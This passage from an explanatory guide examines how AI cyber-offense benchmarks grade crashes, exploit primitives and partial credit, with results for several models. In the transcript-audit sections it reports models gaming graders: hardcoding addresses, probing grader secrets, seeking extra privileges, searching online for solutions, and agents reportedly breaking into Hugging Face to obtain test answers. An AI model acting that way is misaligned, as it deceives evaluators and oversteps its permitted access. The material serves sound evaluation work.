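To rank models, an evaluator also needs to know how large a score difference must be to reflect a real difference in quality. *Out of the BLEU* found that on one-line Python programs, none of the measures it tested could reliably show which of two models people preferred when the models' scores were less than 5 points apart. On a more uniform set of programs from a card game, a 2-point difference was enough.

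Test results can also improve the measure. Dristi and Dwyer retrained CodeScore on their difficult pairs, and its average error on new difficult pairs fell from 0.46 to 0.07. Its error on ordinary pairs rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.48. The new difficult pairs came from the same kinds of small change as the retraining pairs, so CodeScore may have learned to spot those changes without getting better at judging behaviour in general.

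A score that indicates likely success for one model may not do so for the next, especially if developers have trained the new model to write code that resembles reference solutions. Its failures will then look more like the reference than the old model's did. The evaluator therefore has to check the scores again by running a fresh sample of code from each new model.

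## Crashes that lead to no exploit

When a model attacks a program, a crash can look like most of an exploit. An automatic grader can confirm a crash in seconds, so many security benchmarks give credit for one, and some give full marks. But a crash doesn't show which flaw caused it, or whether an attacker could control what happens next.

Suppose a model has to attack the program that reserves memory for a 16-character name and never checks the length. It finds an input that crashes the program but gets no further. Any of these could have happened:

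| What happened | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The crash has another cause | An empty file crashes the program, even after a programmer adds the length check | Run the same input on the repaired program |
| The crash repeats an earlier one | Names of 40, 41 and 42 characters all crash it through the same missing check | Count repairs instead of crashes |
| The fault rarely gives control | The program runs out of memory and stops | Look at the type of fault |
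| This model can't take the crash further | A long name overwrites memory that a better attacker could use | Give the crash to a stronger attacker |

A grader that only looks for a crash treats all four alike.

### Crashes from another cause

A large program usually has more than one flaw, so a model trying to trigger one can trigger another. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 real flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and asked for working exploits. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the targets but used the intended flaw on only 157 of them. Opus 4.6 broke into 36 and used the intended flaw on 15. If models take another route this often when they build a whole exploit, evaluators should expect the same with crashes, which take far less work to produce.

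The usual safeguard is a differential check, in which the grader runs the same submission on the flawed program and the repaired one and gives credit only if the two programs behave differently. For example, an empty file that crashes both earns nothing, but a 40-character name earns credit if it crashes the flawed program while the repaired one rejects it and exits normally.

ExploitBench applies this check to V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact format for compiled programs) in Chrome. Lee and Brumley use three flags for triggering a flaw:

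- The flawed and repaired versions stop with different signals, the codes an operating system uses to report why a program ended.
- AddressSanitizer, a tool that watches for invalid memory access, reports an error in the flawed version.
- The flawed version stops with a memory fault and the repaired version exits cleanly.

A flaw counts as triggered if any of the three is set, so "triggered" doesn't always mean the program crashed. For instance, AddressSanitizer can stop a program at a small memory error that wouldn't crash an ordinary build.

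A differential check shows that the repair affects the crash, which is slightly weaker than showing that the intended flaw caused it. If a developer fixes two faults in one update, a crash through either of them passes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related problem with SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 flaws in JavaScript engines that compares the flawed version with both the repaired version and the newest one. OpenAI found that the public grader couldn't trace crashes to the intended source files accurately enough, which limited scores. It added an agent that investigates the cause of each crash and checks whether repairing the intended files stops it.

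### One flaw, many crashes

Repeated crashes are an old problem in fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that crash it. One missing length check can cause thousands of crashes, because each input damages slightly different memory and the program may fail in a different place. Fuzzing tools therefore try to group similar crashes, for example by the path the program took through its code.

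In 2018 Klees and colleagues tested how well such grouping works. For one program, cxxfilt, a popular fuzzer produced more than 50,000 crashing inputs that it counted as unique, but nine repairs fixed them all. Reporting the number of "unique crashes" would have overstated the number of flaws by a factor of several thousand.

Benchmarks that assign one known flaw per task largely avoid counting the same flaw more than once, since a second crash on the same task adds nothing to the score. Double counting is a risk when a model searches freely for new flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of Mythos Preview on the same software and had each focus on a different file, partly to keep the copies from finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

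### Faults that rarely give control

Some crashes happen because a safeguard stops the program. An assertion, for example, is a check that stops the program if something supposedly impossible happens, before the error can do more damage. A program that runs out of memory also stops, usually without giving an attacker anything to use. In a null-pointer read, the program tries to read from address zero or close to it, and the operating system ends the program because that memory is off limits.

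ExploitBench excludes some crashes that lead to no exploit. It tells models that running out of memory or failing a runtime check does not count as reproducing the crash, and the strictest of its three flags accepts only two memory-fault signals. But a null-pointer read normally produces one of those signals, so it would get the same credit as a far more useful memory error.

A crash that leads to no exploit can still be serious. The most critical flaw that Carlini and colleagues found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, makes the system write to a null pointer. An attacker can't use the flaw to run code, but can use it to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary network connections. Giving that flaw credit only for the crash is fair if the test measures progress towards code execution, but it is far too little credit if the test measures harm.

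### What the lower flags are worth

ExploitBench's 16 flags form five tiers, which Lee and Brumley number from the top:

| Tier | Flags | What they establish | Score with every flag up to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: reaching the code | 2 | The submission ran the repaired function and the repaired lines | 12.5% |
| 4: triggering the flaw | 3 | The flawed version behaved differently or reported a memory error | 31% |
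| 3: engine primitives | 4 | The model can locate and forge objects, and read and write memory inside V8's sandbox | 56% |
| 2: general primitives | 5 | The model can find where three memory regions lie, and read and write outside the sandbox | 88% |
| 1: control | 2 | The model can redirect the program and run code of its choice | 100% |

The sandbox is a barrier around the memory that holds a web page's objects. It should stop a flaw in V8 from giving access to the rest of the browser.

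A model can therefore earn 2/16 (12.5%) by reaching the faulty code, and 5/16 (31%) by also triggering the flaw, without achieving any exploit primitive. The first two flags are especially easy to earn because the model receives the repair and can see which lines changed. Many repairs also come with a test that exercises the flaw, which can help with the next three. Lee and Brumley treat reaching the code as a floor and base their conclusions on results above it.

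In an early version of Lee and Brumley's leaderboard, Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model, averaged exactly two flags on 33 of the 41 bugs. Almost its entire score was this floor, which it reached by running lines that could be identified from the repair.

Kimi K2.6 got further, triggering 16 of the 41 flaws, but it never built a primitive. If it set both lower flags on every bug and all three trigger flags on those 16, its score would be

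(41 × 2 + 16 × 3) / (41 × 16) = 130 / 656 = 20%

That is the most it could have earned, even with its best results from three runs combined.

The lower flags can also put models in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 averaged 29% on the leaderboard in the standard setup. It built engine primitives on 13 bugs and, on one, redirected the program to an address the grader chose. A model that crashed V8 on all 41 bugs but never built a primitive would average 31% and rank above it.

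### From a crash to code execution

Lee and Brumley's paper, from May 2026, gives the number of bugs on which each model set at least one flag in a tier, in any of three runs. The last column counts only code execution:

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Engine primitives | General primitives | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
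| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models that triggered more flaws mostly built engine primitives on more bugs too, but the number of triggered flaws predicts little about the later stages. Kimi K2.6 triggered three more flaws than GLM 5.1, yet only GLM 5.1 built any primitives. Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws and built engine primitives on 12, but never got past the sandbox. Mythos Preview triggered only about a third more flaws than GPT-5.5, but it reached code execution on 18 bugs, while GPT-5.5 in the same setup reached it on none.

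The same table shows that one model may be able to exploit a crash that another cannot. Eight models failed to run their own code on any of these bugs, and an evaluator who had tested only those eight might have concluded that the crashes were not exploitable. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 of the 41 across the standard setup and one with automatic reminders.

The Firefox experiment by Carlini and colleagues is even more direct evidence, because both models started from the same, already known crashes. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, each model made 250 attempts, five on each of 50 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded in writing an exploit 72% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 1%. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits would not have worked unmodified against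 an ordinary user's browser.

Whether a model gets beyond a crash can depend on the test software. Kimi K2.6 built engine primitives on three bugs instead of none when the software reminded it to keep working and submit what it had. Experts can also be wrong about which attacks will fail. Lee and another exploit developer had discussed one possible attack and dismissed it as too complex to work reliably, but Mythos Preview later carried it out.

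A crash is not necessarily a superficial near-miss just because a model stopped there. A stalled attempt shows only that the model couldn't go further with the tools and time it had. To conclude that the crash itself is worthless, an evaluator needs a reason that doesn't depend on the attacker, such as evidence that the program always stops before any memory changes.

### Standings since May

Newer models have largely saturated ExploitBench. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says its Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on the benchmark.

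These figures aren't directly comparable with the early leaderboard, where Mythos Preview led with 69%. The leaderboard averages the share of flags set in each run, as Epoch AI explains. OpenAI's system card combines the flags from five attempts and gives a bug full credit if any attempt reaches code execution, even if the other four fail.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, meaning that it reached code execution on every task, but not necessarily through the assigned flaw. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another known flaw that it recalled. OpenAI believes that exposure to old flaws during training may have inflated the score.

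It therefore built a second set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on these and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The figures are probably rates of code execution, since the original scale gives a model 12.5% just for reaching the code. If so, they include no credit for crashes, and they distinguish the two models much better than the original set does.

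### Crash reproduction as a headline score

Some benchmarks test only whether a model can trigger a crash. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in open-source software. In each task, the model gets a general description of a flaw and must reproduce it. The main score is the share of tasks on which the model succeeds at the first attempt. This skill is useful to defenders, who need to confirm that reported flaws are real, but the score is misleading if readers take it as a measure of how well a model can attack.

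Mythos Preview outscored Opus 4.6 by a much larger ratio on ExploitGym than on CyberGym, where the scores were 83% and 67%. Most of ExploitGym's 520 flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection, but in ExploitGym the model is given the input that triggers the flaw and has to write the exploit. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 12 of the 520 (2%) and Mythos Preview on 107 (21%), about nine times as many.

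Even for Mythos Preview, four out of five of these triggering inputs led to no exploit. More of them might have with more time, since each attempt had a two-hour limit and Mythos Preview used an average of 102 minutes, so it may often have run out. On the other hand, the benchmark ran with standard defences switched off, which made exploitation easier. Nobody knows how many of the flaws that no model has exploited are exploitable at all, so the highest possible score on this part of the benchmark is unknown.

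### Serious flaws that rarely crash

Crash credit can also be too low. V8 speeds up web pages by compiling frequently used JavaScript into machine code while the page is running. Some of the flaws in ExploitBench make V8 produce the wrong machine code. The program then continues with a wrong result and may not touch any forbidden memory. In that case, there is no crash for the grader to detect, and AddressSanitizer usually reports nothing either.

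These flaws are serious. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each bug in the set, and Mythos Preview reached code execution on three of the compiler bugs. None of the publicly available models built a primitive on any compiler bug. But on these bugs, a model that has worked out exactly how the compiler goes wrong gets the same 12.5% as one that has only run the faulty line.

An exploit doesn't always require a crash first, either. ExploitBench grades its flags independently, and on one WebAssembly flaw Mythos Preview built all four engine primitives before it set the crash flag. An evaluator who waited for a crash before checking for anything more serious would have noticed the danger late. For compiler flaws, comparing the flawed and repaired versions' results would give an earlier sign than comparing how they exit.

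### How far to trust severity grades

Grading crashes by severity keeps many minor ones from looking like a breakthrough. Carlini and colleagues had models attack about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They graded the worst crash at each entry point from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. ExploitBench numbers its tiers in the opposite order.

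| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many crashes as the earlier models. Its ten cases of complete control are the more important change, but they make up fewer than one in fifty of its crashes. The counts of less severe crashes may also include repeats, because each project has about seven entry points on average and several of them can lead to the same flaw.

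A tier 5 grade is trustworthy because the model has demonstrated control. Lower grades are harder to interpret because readers may use them to guess what an attacker could do next. For example, a grader might rank a crash from writing outside the permitted memory above one from only reading there, which is sensible on average but often wrong in a particular case. The FFmpeg flaw that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to exploit involves such a write, as does a flaw they found in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. Mythos Preview could not turn the second flaw into an exploit, although the researchers think it could conceivably form part of one.

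A model can also assign the severity after reading the code and the crash report. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Carlini and colleagues asked professional reviewers to check 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

Later results were much worse. Help Net Security describes 27 of Mythos Preview's findings that were listed in the public catalogue of software flaws. The model's severity rating differed from independent scores and the software maintainers' ratings for 14 of them, and it was too high for 13 of those. The model had rated eight flaws critical, and only one kept that rating.

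The samples are small, and neither is likely to be a random selection of the model's findings. But the people judging the 27 findings also had information that the source code doesn't contain. For example, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a tool for running business processes, as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password to exploit it.

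These errors inflate scores, so an evaluator who awards points for predicted severity will give models credit for crashes that sound worse than they are. Predicted severity is better used to decide which crashes people examine first. Even then, someone should check a sample of the low-rated crashes, since one of the 14 disagreements was a flaw the model had rated too low.

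## Exploit stages that are imitated or only described

A grader can observe a crash directly, but an exploit primitive is an ability, so the submission has to demonstrate it. Suppose a model is supposed to use the missing length check in the name program to read a chosen piece of memory. Its submission could earn credit for this stage even if the model can't do that:

- The submission prints "memory read successfully", and the grader only looks for that message.
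- It returns a value or an address that the model saw in an earlier run.
- It reads the memory through a different, easier flaw.
- It comes with a convincing account of an attack that the model never carried out.

A stored address, like a hardcoded test answer, earns credit because the model already has the value the grader checks for. Written descriptions of an exploit stage are a different problem because some graders are designed to accept them.

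### Credit for answering questions

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions for *Cybench*. Each task requires a model to find a flaw and use it to recover a secret piece of text. Many of the tasks were too hard for models at the time, so they also split each task into a series of questions and scored the fraction that a model answered correctly.

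One task involves a login page that asks for one-time passwords. The questions ask which file contains the account credentials, which file contains the flaw, which operator in that file causes it, what type of value gets past the check, and what the secret is. GPT-4o failed only to name the file with the flaw, so it scored 80%. But the next question includes that file's name, which a real attacker wouldn't be told. The score was also too low in one respect, since GPT-4o went on to recover the secret.

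The questions do reveal knowledge that a pass/fail score hides, such as whether a model that failed had at least found the flaw, as *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* points out. However, the models that answer the most questions don't necessarily complete the most tasks. These are the four with the highest question scores, each with one attempt per task:

| Model | Questions answered | Secrets recovered with the questions | Secrets recovered without them |
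|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 46.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.8% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

With the questions to guide them, o1-preview recovered the fewest secrets of the four models and GPT-4o the most, but the difference is only three tasks and could be chance. The gap between answering questions and recovering the secret is much larger. Even if o1-preview answered every question on the four tasks it completed, those tasks would account for only 10 of its 46.8 points, so it must have answered at least 41% of the questions on average in the other 36 tasks without recovering the secret.

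That credit isn't necessarily superficial, because an attacker has to find the flaw. But on the hardest task, which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, none of the models could carry out the attack even though the questions pointed them to the right technique.

Readers can easily confuse subtasks solved with tasks completed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page lists results for eight models as the fraction of subtasks solved. It labels the scale as partial credit, but anyone who misread it would overestimate, almost fivefold, the share of tasks o1-preview completed.

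### Written steps in place of an attack

In some tests, a description can earn full marks. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) studied when agents refuse to attack websites and also measured whether they could carry out the attacks. They set 20 tasks on web pages with planted flaws. To pass, an agent must identify the flaw's type and its location on the site, and show that it understands how to exploit the flaw. The grading rules accept "a working proof-of-concept or detailed exploitation steps" as evidence of that understanding. A model judge scores the agent's output 1 or 0.

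Jones and colleagues argue that a good plan is useful to an attacker, who could carry it out or give it to a weaker model that is less likely to refuse. Their argument concerns nine further tasks in which agents only planned tests of real websites. They didn't score ability on these tasks because they knew of no flaws in the websites. The argument is a good reason to worry about an agent that writes attack plans for anyone who asks, but it doesn't show that the plans would work.

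Plans often fail on the details. A plan for the name program might correctly say to overwrite the neighbouring memory and redirect the program. But many systems place code at random addresses, so the attacker first has to find the address to redirect it to. A model that can't find that address can still write the plan, and a judge may well pass it.

Some task-specific rules are stricter. For example, if a site fails to check who is requesting a private record, the agent has to demonstrate access to other people's data. The judge still has to determine from the agent's output whether it really gained that access.

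The full log of a run is better evidence than the agent's own report. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, an automatic system summarises the log and then judges which checkpoints the agent reached. If an agent claims to have found a password but its commands returned only errors, the log contradicts the claim, but the system can detect this only if the summary includes the errors.

### Signs of an attack that had no effect

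Even a grader that monitors the target can count a sign of an attack as its effect. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading protected files or logging in as an administrator. Zhu and colleagues found faults in two of the checks.

One check was for an attack that extracts information from a database by timing its replies. The attacker asks the database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, so a slow reply confirms the guess. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, but a command can appear in the log even if the database never executes it. This fault inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points, or 13 of the 40 tasks.

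The other check was meant to test whether agents could make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had received a request, so agents could pass by sending one themselves from the same network, without attacking the application. The researchers became suspicious when agents consistently passed this check in trial runs. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers blocked direct requests.

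Zhu and colleagues report that their repairs cut the overestimate by 33 percentage points. This appears to be the rounded-up effect of the timing repair alone, since they don't give a combined figure. The benchmark's developers announced both fixes in *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, found another kind of false success in its internal version of CVE-Bench. In at least 4% of the logs, an agent passed by crashing the server instead of exploiting the assigned flaw. CAISI calls this grader gaming, which means using a gap in the grading to score well without doing the intended task. However, the original CVE-Bench accepts taking a site offline as one of its eight goals. Whether a crash should count as a success depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure damage or the ability to exploit a particular flaw.

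### Checks that require the ability itself

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench requires a submission to use each primitive on a new problem. To test whether the submission can read memory inside V8's sandbox, the grader writes a random number there, gives the submission its location, and compares the submission's answer with the number. A success message or a value saved from an earlier run won't match. The number has 32 bits, so a guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right, and the submission gets only one try per round.

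A submission might also hardcode an address that the model saw once, so the grader runs it for three rounds, rearranging the memory each time, and gives credit only if it passes all three. A submission with a hardcoded address fails as soon as the object at that address moves, while one that works out the address each round can still pass.

The grader receives the results through a channel separate from the program's printed output. Otherwise, a submission could fake a pass by printing the output the grader expects.

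Models also have V8's source code and may modify and rebuild it while they work, for example to add debugging messages. An exploit that works only on a modified copy would be no use against a real browser, so the grader runs every submission on unmodified copies.

The top two stages also use random values. To show that it can redirect the program, a submission has to send the program to a random address. To show that it can run code of its choice, the submission has to perform an action that ordinary JavaScript can't, using random text that changes each round. A submission that controls only where the program goes next therefore can't get credit for running its own code.

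Random challenges work only if the submission can't look up the answers. Lee and Brumley closed two loopholes in early prototypes. One exposed the grader's secrets on disk, and the other let a submission imitate a crash through its exit code.

### What the checks miss

Some real exploits get no credit because they don't work every time. If an exploit works with probability q in each round, and the rounds are independent, then

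chance of credit per submission = q³

An exploit that works half the time therefore has only a 12.5% chance of earning credit per submission. A model can submit as often as it likes and keeps any flag it earns, so the chance rises to 93% after 20 submissions. For an exploit that works one time in ten, the chance after 20 submissions is still only 2%.

Lee and Brumley accept this drawback because they want to measure exploits that work reliably on the tested system. The omission is significant for an evaluator who is more concerned about harm, because an attacker who can try thousands of computers may be happy with an exploit that works on a tenth of them.

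The flags can also give too much credit, because a model may read memory in one submission and write it in another without ever doing both in the same program. Lee and Brumley allow this so that models can develop each part separately. A model credited with every primitive may therefore still have to do most of the work of combining them.

The checks also don't show whether a model invented an exploit or remembered it. The flaws are public, so a model could recall a complete exploit from its training data. A recalled exploit that works out its addresses each time it runs will pass all three rounds. Lee and Brumley saw models recalling general techniques rather than complete exploits, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every run.

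### Looking for cheating in the transcripts

Lee and Brumley also searched the transcripts and scores automatically for 11 kinds of problem, and used the results to decide what to examine by hand. The search found 429 submissions with a fixed address in them and 21 more serious incidents, in which models looked for information about the grader, tried to gain extra privileges, or tried to write files outside their workspace. None of these submissions or incidents earned credit.

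The 429 submissions are good evidence that the repeated rounds were necessary, but they weren't necessarily all attempts to cheat. A fixed address may be a guess or a placeholder, and one model can submit the same mistake many times. The audit also covered only 615 runs. Nine models with three runs on each of 41 bugs would make 1,107 runs, so the figures probably don't describe the whole experiment.

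An automatic search of this kind finds only problems someone thought to look for. CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used AI models to review them. It gave the reviewers a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples and an "other" category. On Cybench, it found that in at least 0.3% of the logs, a model had succeeded by searching the internet for the secret or a published solution.

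According to CAISI, the reviewers were better at spotting unintended solutions when they knew the intended one. But a solution written up for reviewers can reach the models under test. CAISI suggests that developers consider sharing such material only on request.

### A captured secret and the intended flaw

In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the grader generates a new secret and stores it where a program can read it only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the model captures the secret and a judge, itself an AI agent, finds that the model used the intended flaw. The judge sees the transcript, the task materials and every file the model produced.

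The second condition makes a large difference:

| Model | Secrets captured | Rejected by the judge | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 69 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 90 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 11 | 54 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The judge rejected 206 of the 575 captures, or 36%. Mythos Preview is 8% ahead of GPT-5.5 by captures but 31% ahead by successes.

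In most of the rejected captures, the model really had run unauthorised code rather than imitated an exploit. Usually it had noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. In rarer cases, it decided that the intended flaw was not exploitable and searched the software for another. Anyone assessing how dangerous a model is should therefore look at the captures as well as the successes.

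Wang and colleagues use successes as their main score because old software often has easier flaws, which a model may already know about. Requiring the intended flaw makes comparisons between models fairer and suits defenders who want to know how serious a particular flaw is.

A model might also capture a secret with someone else's solution. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and obtained test solutions.

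Even a success that meets both conditions may not work on a normally protected system. When the researchers turned standard defences back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. ExploitBench keeps V8's sandbox on throughout, so its higher flags don't have this weakness.

### Judges and mechanical checks

Wang and colleagues used language-model judges because identifying the flaw behind an exploit can require following a long transcript, looking things up and reasoning about the code. Two judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Opus 4.6, assessed the 313 captures by five of the models. The judges agreed on 94%, and people decided the other 19.

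The researchers also tested the judges on 58 runs that two people had labelled independently. The GPT-5.5 judge got all of them right. The Opus 4.6 judge made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that used an unrelated flaw.

Only the Opus 4.6 judge assessed Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself. In the labelled runs, it wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits (7%) that used unrelated flaws. If it made this mistake at the same rate with Mythos Preview, about five of the 157 successes should not have counted. Two mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, but Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 successes, so errors on this scale wouldn't change which model comes first.

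Lee and Brumley prefer purely mechanical checks because a model judge's verdict can depend on which model is used and can change between runs. Their grader always gives the same result for the same submission and random values. This matters especially when developers use the score as a training reward, since the model being trained would otherwise learn partly from random variation in the verdicts. They also think text is poor evidence for exploit stages because a claimed ability can look much like a demonstrated one.

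Both arguments are sound, but a mechanical check can establish what an exploit does, while the judge is meant to decide which flaw made it possible. Lee and Brumley say their checks are tied to the intended flaw by design and need no separate review. That seems too optimistic, because a submission that reads memory through a different flaw could pass the same random challenge.

They do recommend ExploitGym's secret over their own final check for measuring how many flaws lead to any kind of code execution. A secret works with many kinds of software, and any route to it counts. Their check depends on details of V8 and rejects some exploits that do run unauthorised code, such as those that finish by calling an existing program. But it also excludes shortcuts that wouldn't work against a real browser, such as a leftover debugging feature.

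A differential check, which runs the exploit on both the original program and a repaired copy, could do part of the judge's work. If the exploit also succeeds on the repaired copy, it doesn't depend on the intended flaw, and the grader can reject it without a judge. If it fails there, the repair may have removed the flaw the exploit used, or it may only have moved something in memory whose location the exploit relies on. Someone still has to examine the exploit to tell which.

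## Scoring rules that make partial credit harder to inflate

After a grader records which tests a program passes, the evaluator has to combine the results into a score. The usual choice is the pass rate, but other rules give less credit to superficial near-misses. These rules use the same test results, so evaluators can switch to them without writing new tests or running any program again.

### Six scores from the same results

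Suppose a suite has 100 tests. An empty program passes 20 of them, another 60 are easy, and the last 20 are hard. Five programs get these results:

| Program | Passes among the 20 an empty program passes | Passes among the 60 easy tests | Passes among the 20 hard tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Memoriser, which stores answers it has seen | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Brute force, which is too slow for large inputs | 20 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
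| Sound method with one slip | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct program | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

An evaluator could use any of these rules:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | passed / total |
| Floor-corrected rate | (passed − floor) / (ceiling − floor) |
| Squared pass rate | (passed / total)² |
| Weighted rate | weight of the passed tests / weight of all tests |
| Grouped score | sum of the marks for groups with no failed test |
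| Full pass only | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |

For the weighted rate, let a hard test have a weight of 3, an easy one 1, and a test that an empty program passes 0. The 20 hard tests then count as much as the 60 easy ones. For the grouped score, let the easy tests form one group and the hard tests another, each worth half the marks. The programs then score:

| Rule | Stub | Memoriser | Brute force | Sound method, one slip | Correct |
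|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Floor-corrected rate | 0 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Squared pass rate | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Weighted rate | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Grouped score | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Full pass only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the floor removes the stub's credit but leaves the memoriser and the brute-force program with most of theirs. With squaring, replacing brute force with a correct program adds 0.36 instead of 0.20. But squaring also reduces low scores proportionally more, whatever their cause, so brute force goes from scoring 2.7 times as much as the sound method to 7 times as much.

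The memoriser gets no marks under grouping because it fails ten of the 60 easy tests. If it had stored all 60 answers, it would get 0.5. Smaller groups could let it keep some marks. With six groups of ten easy tests, a memoriser whose ten failures all fell into one group would keep five-sixths of the easy marks, or 0.42 in total. If the failures fell at random, each group would have only about a 14% chance of containing none.

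No rule in the table ranks the sound method above brute force. The ten easy tests that the sound method passes must be among the 60 that brute force passes here, so brute force passes everything the sound method does and 50 more tests. Any rule that never lowers a score for passing an extra test must therefore score brute force at least as high.

If the sound method had still passed ten hard tests after its slip, instead of ten easy ones, it would outscore brute force whenever each hard test had a weight above 6. But which tests a program still passes after a slip is largely luck, and a program that stored the answers to ten hard tests would get the same bonus.

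An evaluator can't reliably reward the sound method from these 100 results alone. Tests of the program's separate parts or an estimate of the repair effort could provide the missing information. Li and colleagues had a model judge compare failed programs with a correct one and classify each repair as a small patch, moderate changes or a rewrite. The sound method needs a small patch and the brute-force program needs a rewrite, so ranking them by repair effort reverses their order by pass rate.

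### High marks for wrong solutions

Programming contests ran into these problems decades before AI evaluators did. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual contest for secondary-school pupils, began in 1989 with a single problem and human graders. *20 Years of IOI Competition Tasks* (Verhoeff, 2009) reproduces the original marking scheme, which gave up to 10 of the 100 points for simulating single moves in a puzzle, up to 15 for an attempt at finding the shortest solution, and 5 for getting the program to produce any results.

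When the IOI switched to automatic grading in 1994, the organisers could no longer give credit for steps such as reading and storing the input correctly, because test runs can't show that a program has done this if it prints nothing. Instead, they sometimes asked for extra output from a simpler calculation. A benchmark could likewise ask for an intermediate result to give credit to a program with a sound method and one slip, if the program computes that result correctly before the slip affects the answer.

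By the early 2000s, the organisers were dividing each task's 100 points among its test inputs. Forišek (2006), in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, went through the IOI tasks from 2003 to 2005, looking for wrong algorithms that were easy to find, easy to write and scored far too much. Four tasks had one. Two of the algorithms are "greedy", meaning that they take whatever looks best at each step:

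| Task | Wrong approach | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a rectangle around an exact number of points | Try possibilities until time runs out, then print the best one found | 80 |
| Choose part of a network with as many links as possible | Greedy choice, with a coin flip between two likely answers | 90 or more |
| Plan a postman's route on a grid | Greedy route, repeated with one choice changed each time | 45 |
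| Win a game of removing counters from two piles | Make the piles equal whenever possible | 70 |

On the rectangle task, several contestants submitted a correct algorithm that was a little too slow for the larger inputs. It scored about 40 points, half as many as the incorrect algorithm. The organisers had made the inputs that large to defeat one brute-force program they knew about.

Weighting tests by input size can backfire. In the counter game, the wrong strategy solved every large input and failed only on several small ones written by hand, so extra marks for large inputs would have raised its score.

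Forišek blames careless test data for the high scores on the postman and counter tasks, but considers the other two unsuitable for this kind of grading. On the network task, the coin flip earns at least half marks on average, whatever inputs the organisers choose. The rectangle task could probably have worked if it had required a count of the smallest rectangles, because brute-force programs would then have run out of time on the larger inputs.

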